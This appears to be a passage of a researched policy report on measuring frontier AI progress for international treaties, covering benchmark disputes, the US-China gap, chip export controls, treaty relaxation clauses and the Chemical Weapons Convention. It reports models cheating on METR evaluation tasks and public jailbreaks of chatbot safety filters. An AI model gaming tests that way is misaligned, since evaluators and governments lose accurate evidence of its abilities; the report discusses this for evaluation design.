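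Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the model has not done the task, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although a government worried about cyberattacks might care that the model could break into the test. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids this choice but leaves almost no evidence from the longest tasks. If a treaty restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's standard method but illegal under the other two.

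METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend.

The ARC Prize Foundation's results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning setting was "none".

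Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the standard harness made Sol look much weaker than it was. The complaint had merit, since people who use a model normally keep the two settings on, but OpenAI also gained from enabling them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With that harness for both models, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent.

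ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, which would be useful in a dispute over which country is ahead. A treaty that capped capability would have to be based on the higher score, because a user who wanted to do harm would choose the best software available. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

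### Is progress speeding up?

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Ten days later his company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 5.5. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that was attributable to AI.

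The two statements can both be true. Amodei gave no figure, while the card's threshold required that the pace double, that the increase last, and that AI be the cause. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Someone could fairly call that drastic even though it would fall short of the threshold.

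A few months of data also show little about whether AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At 1.5 times that pace, it would gain an extra 1.75 points in three months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so one ordinary model release can move the index as much as that extra gain.

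Even so, the wording mattered. Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, and a strong description of the pace helped his case. In the system card, the company had to decide whether it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. A government could quote either document accurately and leave out the other.

Newer evidence supports Amodei's claim more strongly than the card does. METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz reports that they estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. They also estimated that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

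That conclusion depends on how one attributes the increase. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI causes 60 percent of the rise, AI alone has raised it to only 1.6, so a strict reader could still deny that AI had doubled it. The estimate also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could fit a single jump in otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger if one includes models that Anthropic uses internally, but outsiders cannot test those.

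In other results from November, AI did much worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI found that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. The figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which also reports OpenAI's caution that employees may have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents. The agents complete fewer than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than the 11.3 hours METR measured for Sol.

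In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between forecast and practice is growing.

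METR has tried to include messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

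Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can check their work quickly. Suppose an agent completes 46 percent of three-hour tasks and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check each attempt. Each attempt then saves the researcher 83 minutes on average and takes 20 to check, for a net gain of about an hour. Naam and METR may therefore both be right, Naam about how much AI can do alone and METR about the pace of progress. A state arguing that its models are harmless and a limit should be lifted could cite the failures on real work, while a state that feared a rival's sudden advance could cite the acceleration.

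### How far China is behind

Published estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to more than a year, partly because they measure different things. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score on its capability index. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* instead used a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. On that measure, the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Many users' questions are too easy to reveal differences between the best models, so this method tends to understate the gap.

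Estimates also differ for a single model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said the model was about three to six months behind the leading models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 and estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI used some questions that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology.

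Amodei, who works at a leading AI company, wrote in November that the best American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

All these figures express a difference in capability as time, so they depend on the pace of progress. At 14 index points a year, a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points. If the American pace doubled, the same 8 points would equal a lead of only three and a half months, even though the Chinese models had not caught up at all. A Chinese developer that stayed exactly seven months behind would instead trail by about 16 points. In either case, an official could truthfully say that the gap had changed or that it had stayed the same, depending on whether it was measured in months or index points.

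Comparing public release dates can also misstate the American lead over China. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A comparison of public releases would have missed up to four months of that lead. It would also miss any Chinese model that a laboratory or the army kept secret.

A small gap between American and Chinese AI systems can support three different policies. Opponents of a slowdown say the United States would lose its lead. Supporters of export controls say every chip sold to China matters more when the race is close, while chip sellers say the small gap shows that the controls have failed. A large gap suggests that the United States has time to be careful, but an official could also use it to argue that selling a few older chips would do little harm.

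Amodei delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and called this "very substantial", which is reasonable if the United States' lead is six to 12 months, since six weeks would use up 12 to 23 percent of it. But he also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). These positions are compatible, but each depends on a lead that nobody outside the two countries' laboratories can measure well.

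### Chip export controls

The US limits on selling AI chips to China show how a government can loosen a restriction on disputed technical grounds. They are national rules, not a treaty, so China never agreed to them and the US can change them on its own.

The first US rules on chip exports to China, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded set levels of computing speed and of connection speed to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the computing speed but had slower connections. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 as well in 2023, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 too, but it reversed this within months and agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25 percent share. The H200 has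 more than six times the computing speed of the H20. In January 2026 the department adopted a rule to review export applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Supporters of the sales argued that China was about to make equivalent chips anyway and that exports would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Bloomberg reported that officials had pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked chips. By published estimates, it performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, about 1.7 times as many as the 180 quadrillion of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system. But each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as each of Nvidia's, and the system uses nearly four times as much power.

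The number of chips China can make matters more than the speed of one system. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At about a third of the speed of Nvidia's chips, these would equal roughly 62,000 of them, and Nvidia sells millions a year. Later official estimates of Huawei's capacity were reportedly much higher. American agencies can only estimate the true figure, which Huawei and its suppliers know.

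The argument for the sales is also partly self-defeating. If Huawei could supply China with enough good chips, few Chinese companies would need the H200, so the exports would earn little and create little dependence. If it could not, each H200 would add computing power that China could not get at home. A serious part of the case for the sales was that they might still slow Huawei by taking away its customers, but Beijing could prevent this by telling its companies to buy Chinese chips. It had already discouraged them from buying the H20.

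The people who know the most about the market also have the most at stake. Nvidia earns money from exports, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The United States loosened the rules for the H200, then tightened them in other respects in November 2026. A government that finds a mistake in its own rules can tighten them overnight, but under a treaty it would need the other parties' consent.

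### Claims that nobody can check compliance

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see when the training starts. The company bars its newest models from research on more capable successors for 14 days, but it exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts.

Some outside evidence supports the claim of a delay. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that there was some delay, but not that the dates are right.

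A promise may be verifiable even if nobody has checked it. An inspector with access to a data centre's records could see when a large training run began. Distinguishing safety research from other research would be harder, since studying how a model deceives people can also show how to make it more capable. A government that claims a limit is impossible to verify should have to show that a serious attempt failed, because it could otherwise make the claim true by refusing to admit inspectors.

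### Who could judge the claims

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest expert support. More than 100 specialists contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. It reviews the available evidence and does not recommend policies. But its authors have no right to see companies' internal data, so they could not have tested METR's claim about Anthropic's secret models. A yearly report is also slow for a dispute about the past three months, although shorter updates are published. The United States supported the first edition but did not back the second, in February 2026.

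The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which makes it harder for one government to dominate the panel. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Like Bengio's group, the panel cannot order a company to open its files, and its mandate excludes military AI. It could help smaller states judge whether the great powers' claims are plausible, but the United States would probably not accept its findings.

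National AI security institutes can run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States have examined leading models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Their staff can handle classified information about weapons, which an academic panel normally cannot. The institutes are independent of the companies they test but not of their governments. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the US commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but Chinese officials had no reason to trust them. An institute also cannot test a rival's model unless the rival has released it.

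Evaluators working inside companies see the most. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says that evaluators should own none of its shares.

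These terms are much better than those for the evaluation of Sol in June, when METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on secret information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

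METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of greater access. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In its summary, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

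Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell compares them with the resident teams of examiners at large banks and calls the scheme a pilot. Anthropic chose to invite METR, so the arrangement lacks the legal force of bank supervision. A treaty would also need evaluators in Chinese laboratories, and officials in Washington would have to trust their reports without seeing the evidence behind them.

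The two governments could try a joint measurement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear explosions in 1988. Each would bring secret tasks to the other's laboratory, run them on a model there and take home only the scores. They would have to agree beforehand which harness to use, how to count cheating and how much computing power the model could use on each task. Even then, inspectors would need a way to confirm that the model they tested was the laboratory's best.

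## Relaxing a treaty by its own rules

Two governments that agreed on what an AI system could do would still need a way to decide whether a treaty's limits should change. Some treaties include one, and the simplest is a sunset clause, which states used in an early attempt to restrict a weapon that barely existed.

### The Hague balloon declaration

In December 1898 Russia proposed that the coming peace conference at The Hague ban dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but people were already speculating about aircraft in future wars, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day could not be steered and would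 drop their few explosives on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a steerable airship might one day strike the decisive point of a battle and shorten a war. He wanted governments to decide again once they knew what such aircraft could do.

The declaration of July 1899 covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC text), so nobody had to reinterpret it to include the aeroplane. By the time it expired on 4 September 1905, Ferdinand von Zeppelin had flown a large rigid airship and the Wright brothers an aeroplane. The next peace conference, delayed partly by the Russo-Japanese War, did not meet until 1907, so the ban lapsed without any government having to vote against it.

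The 1907 conference renewed the ban until the close of a third conference. But progress in flight had made many states more cautious, especially the great powers, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join the renewal (lagen.nu). The first four had been parties to the original declaration (Dutch Treaty Database). Austria-Hungary signed the renewal but never ratified it. Britain and the United States ratified it. Britain had stayed out in 1899, but as an island that relied on its navy for protection, it now had good reason to want the ban.

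The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is still formally in force. It has had little effect because it applies only in wars between its parties. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed London from 1915.

The states that declined to renew the ban could argue that it was unnecessary, because the 1907 conference also extended the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by whatever means", which covered attacks from the air. But the accuracy Crozier hoped for was still decades away. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the bomber crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Five years was a reasonable period for learning about a new technology, but the ban expired on schedule regardless of whether anyone had learned what Crozier wanted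 to know.

### Finke's criteria for loosening an AI agreement

Finke presented the fullest analysis of relaxation conditions for AI at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. He assumes an agreement that caps training compute and asks what should have to happen before the parties raise the cap. He found little to copy in the arms control and environmental treaties he reviewed. None of them names an achievement that would end it, and their exit provisions mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early. The naval escalator clause did loosen limits when a stated condition was met, but it appeared in treaties later than the 1922 one he reviewed.

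Finke judges conditions by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks a real fall in risk, even when companies are working to satisfy it and opponents to prevent it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps to change its mind.
3. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

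The ranking depends on his assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would expect large economic gains from AI. Less worried governments would give more weight to the other three criteria.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
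| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

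"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It scores best on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to turn it into a precise condition. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out conditions that address AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions, because Finke worries that the organisation alone might set them too loosely or too strictly. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

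The signatories may find it hard to agree on the conditions. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO, 33 states, would sign. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept them would be only 18 percent. He suggests that a smaller group of states could decide instead. Without such a rule, a government that wanted no limits could reject both the conditions and the extension, and the agreement would presumably expire as the balloon declaration did.

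### How each condition can fail

An agreement with a fixed expiry date can end without any progress on safety. Finke warns that developers who expect it to lapse could spend its last years collecting data and buying chips, which they could use to run existing models in the meantime. A company with 100,000 H100 chips, working at 40 percent of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of the expiry date, 100 times the cap in the MIRI draft. The agreement could also last too long. If researchers solved the main safety problems in the second year, a single party could make everyone wait three more years by refusing to amend it.

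A council of experts could respond to evidence, but governments would choose the experts. A government in favour of relaxation could appoint people who already agreed with it, and AI companies employ or fund many of the people qualified to serve. If the council decided by consensus, a government opposed to relaxation could block it by appointing one member who was never satisfied. The parties might also disagree about what the council should assess. Finke gives the example of asking it how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government worried mainly about unemployment could accept the answer and still refuse to raise the cap.

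The council could instead judge solutions to specific technical problems, such as building AI systems with provable safety guarantees. In one proposal that Finke describes, researchers would extract the algorithm a network has learned and attach a mathematical proof that it meets certain requirements. A developer could satisfy this condition with a system too weak to be dangerous or a requirement too narrow to matter, so Finke suggests requiring the proven systems to deliver a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. But many developers consider such proofs intractable, so an opponent of raising the cap could insist on them and be fairly confident that it would never rise.

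Safety benchmarks are easier to pass, and sometimes they are too easy. Finke cites an experiment on filters meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat them, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have loosened its limits for a system with a serious weakness.

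The length of a test can decide its result. Suppose testers have a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of defeating a system's safeguards. They would have a 74 percent chance of failing in a 3,000-hour test, but would almost certainly succeed in a 50,000-hour one. If the condition for relaxing the treaty were that testers never succeed, supporters of relaxation would argue for a short test and opponents for a long one, and both could defend their choice on technical grounds.

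Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which would let an opponent of relaxation keep asking for more. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, which would benefit developers whenever nobody had run the right test. He recommends starting from a result that would convince everyone, such as one from a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Parties to a treaty would find it easier to agree on such a test before any of them had a result to defend.

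If a treaty could be relaxed on the condition that no incidents occurred, the AI systems that remained legal could provide the evidence. But companies could hide incidents or blame them on users, and an opponent of relaxation could cause one deliberately. That would not be difficult. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository's count of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The absence of incidents would also be weak evidence about larger models, since it might only mean that the cap was working.

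Finally, Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a "globally-monitored AI development project". Governments could satisfy this condition by founding a joint institute while keeping their best researchers and data at home. Even a real joint project would reduce the risk only if its directors put enough of its resources into safety. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could block relaxation by staying out. Finke adds that states may hesitate to create an organisation that could become more powerful than they are.

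He also considers requiring every party to submit a plan for coping with advanced AI. A government could comply with an empty plan, or keep the condition from being met by submitting nothing. Under the Paris climate agreement, new national plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by September.

### Who can change the limits

The MIRI draft and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* show how much depends on voting rules, because most of their other provisions are nearly identical. The second draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Both set the same compute thresholds and have no end date. To leave either treaty, a state must give 12 months' notice and first hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

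In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the treaty, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body proposes changes to the compute thresholds, and either country can veto them. The two countries can also amend any article if they agree. Other parties may send recommendations but have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does if only one of the two governments is under that pressure. If both wanted a higher cap, no other country could stop them, although all would share the risk.

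Scher and colleagues list achievements that might justify lifting the restrictions, including a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. But these achievements appear in their explanation of the treaty, and the treaty's articles on training limits and amendments do not require the Council to wait for them.

The head of the technical body can also exempt activities considered safe, such as medical AI, from the cap itself unless the United States or China objects. The same official can change the thresholds for 30 days without prior approval if waiting would create a security risk. The book's draft contains a similar emergency power, and neither draft limits it to lowering the thresholds. A government might argue that a country outside the treaty was about to overtake its members and that the low cap was therefore the security risk. The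 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three days, and the model would still exist after the higher cap expired. Under the MIRI draft, however, the American and Chinese inspectors could still refuse to approve the run.

The book's draft has a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No member has a veto. The council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on a new threshold, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap for everyone, but an exemption for a single project needs two thirds of the council.

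Amendments to the treaty's articles are much harder to pass. Under Article XIV, a third of the parties must support an amendment before it gets formal consideration, and a single negative vote defeats it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This reverses the usual burden, since a government has to act to stop a change it dislikes. A small country without AI specialists might miss the deadline. Still, if 150 parties each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the amendment would fail 78 percent of the time.

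The draft requires a stricter procedure to change an article's purpose or the voting rules, but a majority of the council can change definitions and methods of implementation. The draft expressly lets the same majority change the training thresholds, the most important numbers in the treaty, and sets no maximum for such a change. A majority could therefore effectively end the treaty by raising the thresholds a millionfold, though a tenfold increase might pass as a technical adjustment. Negotiators could avoid disputes over which increases are technical by limiting how much a majority may raise the thresholds in one year.

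| | MIRI draft | Book's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise the cap | United States and China together | Majority of a 15-member council | The parties, under conditions they all accept |
| If they cannot agree | The cap stays | The cap stays | The agreement ends or continues for two years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | Four months |

The drafts call for a full review conference every three years. According to Scholefield and colleagues, others have proposed reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year or even every couple of months. Frequent reviews would help the parties keep up with algorithmic progress, but each would also give them an opportunity to ask for a higher cap.

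### A request for a tenfold increase

Suppose the United States announces a training method that it says makes AI models safe, and asks the other parties to raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Under either MIRI-linked draft, the others might first ask whether developing the method broke the restrictions on capability research. A pure safety method might be exempt, but a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too.

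Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have to add the new method to its list of approved techniques. If both countries' inspectors approved, American developers could then train a model just below the existing cap, and the technical body could test it. The test would provide evidence, but only about a model a tenth as large as the ones the United States wanted to build.

China might then sincerely doubt that the method would work at the larger scale. It might also refuse a sound request because American companies had more chips and would benefit first, or demand easier access to chips in return for its consent. If it refused, the cap would stay where it was. If Brazil had invented the method instead, it could only send the two governments a recommendation.

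Under the book's draft, the head of the agency could put the American request to the council, which might approve it within two days. The United States would need eight votes if all 15 members took part, and it could win even if China and Russia voted against the request. They would then have to accept the new cap or begin the long process of leaving. Great powers might not join a treaty that let smaller states outvote them on such a question.

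A higher cap would also apply to every developer, including those that did not use the safe method. Exempting only training runs that used it would make more sense. But under the book's draft, this safer option needs ten votes, two more than raising the cap for everyone.

Finke's proposal would strengthen the United States' bargaining position. If the United States made the request in the second year, the organisation might still be working on the conditions, and the other parties could ask it to study the method. In the fifth year, the United States could reject any conditions its method failed to meet and refuse an extension. The agreement would then end, and American companies could train models of any size. The other parties might therefore accept a tenfold increase even if they doubted the evidence.

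### The EU postpones its own rules

The European Union has already relaxed part of its AI Act. The Act differs from a treaty between rivals because it is EU legislation, so a large enough majority of governments can outvote the rest and courts can enforce the result. But the dispute over relaxing it involved the same choice between a fixed date and a condition.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as software used in hiring, lending and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due a year later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on European competitiveness for the EU, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The strongest argument for a pause was that European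 standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and many governments had not yet appointed supervisory authorities.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed what amounted to a relaxation condition. The duties would apply six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case this took too long. The European Parliament and the member governments removed the condition and kept only the deadlines. In Finke's terms, they preferred verifiability to accuracy. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the standards may be ready much earlier or still be unfinished by then. The Commission's version would also have given companies a reason to slow down the standards, which their own experts help to write.

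The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the wider package of digital reforms, calling it a historic rollback of rights. The EU's data protection authorities also worried about postponing core protections while AI was changing quickly. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The delay therefore gave companies 16 more months to sell hiring or lending software that may stay outside the rules for years.

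The same law tightened the AI Act in other respects. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Pressure for the ban grew after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Parliament and the governments also kept a requirement, which the Commission had wanted to drop, that companies register certain systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

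No AI breakthrough prompted this delay, and its supporters did not have to show that high-risk systems had become safer. The EU can change the dates again by majority vote, but in a treaty that requires consensus, the states that had gained most from a relaxation could veto any attempt to reverse it.

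## Treaties that withstood pressure or grew stricter

Treaties that collapse attract more study than treaties that hold, so the ABM, INF and naval treaties make international limits look more fragile than they are. Governments tightened the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as technology changed, and they have kept a 1995 ban on blinding lasers unchanged. In each case, some governments or companies had technical arguments for the exceptions they wanted.

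### The Chemical Weapons Convention and new nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm "through its chemical action on life processes". Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. If a government's chemists invent a new poison for use against people, the ban covers it as soon as they make it, without an amendment to the treaty.

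The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Schedule 1, the strictest list, covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. A nerve agent missing from the lists is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors are less likely to find it.

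Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, were not listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2019. In March 2018 attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the schedule. Russia denied any part in the attack and proposed adding five families, including Novichok-type chemicals that it said the United States had developed, according to AFP's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019).

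According to CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), the OPCW's Executive Council approved the Western proposal in January 2019 but rejected the Russian one in February, after many delegations questioned whether the fifth family met the criteria. In April Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the conference of all the parties.

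A single vote against an ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention defeats it, but the convention treats changes to its lists of chemicals as technical, so two thirds of those voting can adopt them. Russia could delay the Western proposal but probably not stop it, and it could still get its own chemicals listed by making a deal. It revised the fifth family of chemicals in its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the formal proceedings took a few seconds and ended in applause. The changes, the first ever made to the lists, took effect for every party on 7 June 2020 without ratification.

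### Knockout gas and the police exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among its permitted purposes but does not define law enforcement. CBW Events explains that such ambiguities were compromises that helped negotiators agree on the whole text. This one became more dangerous as drug companies discovered compounds that act very selectively on the central nervous system, because a government could develop them as weapons while calling them police equipment.

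In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 people. 129 hostages died in the siege, according to the US State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

Supporters of knockout gases hoped to put people to sleep without killing them. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board thought in 2003 that chemists were unlikely to find a compound with a sufficient margin of safety. It later gave three reasons: an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the police need it to work fast. Suppose people beside an air vent breathe in ten times as much of the drug as people at the far wall. If the police release enough to put everyone at the wall to sleep, a drug that kills at five times the sleeping dose will kill the people beside the vent.

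In December 2021 the parties adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares aerosolised use of these chemicals "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If abstentions had counted as votes against, the decision would have fallen one vote short.

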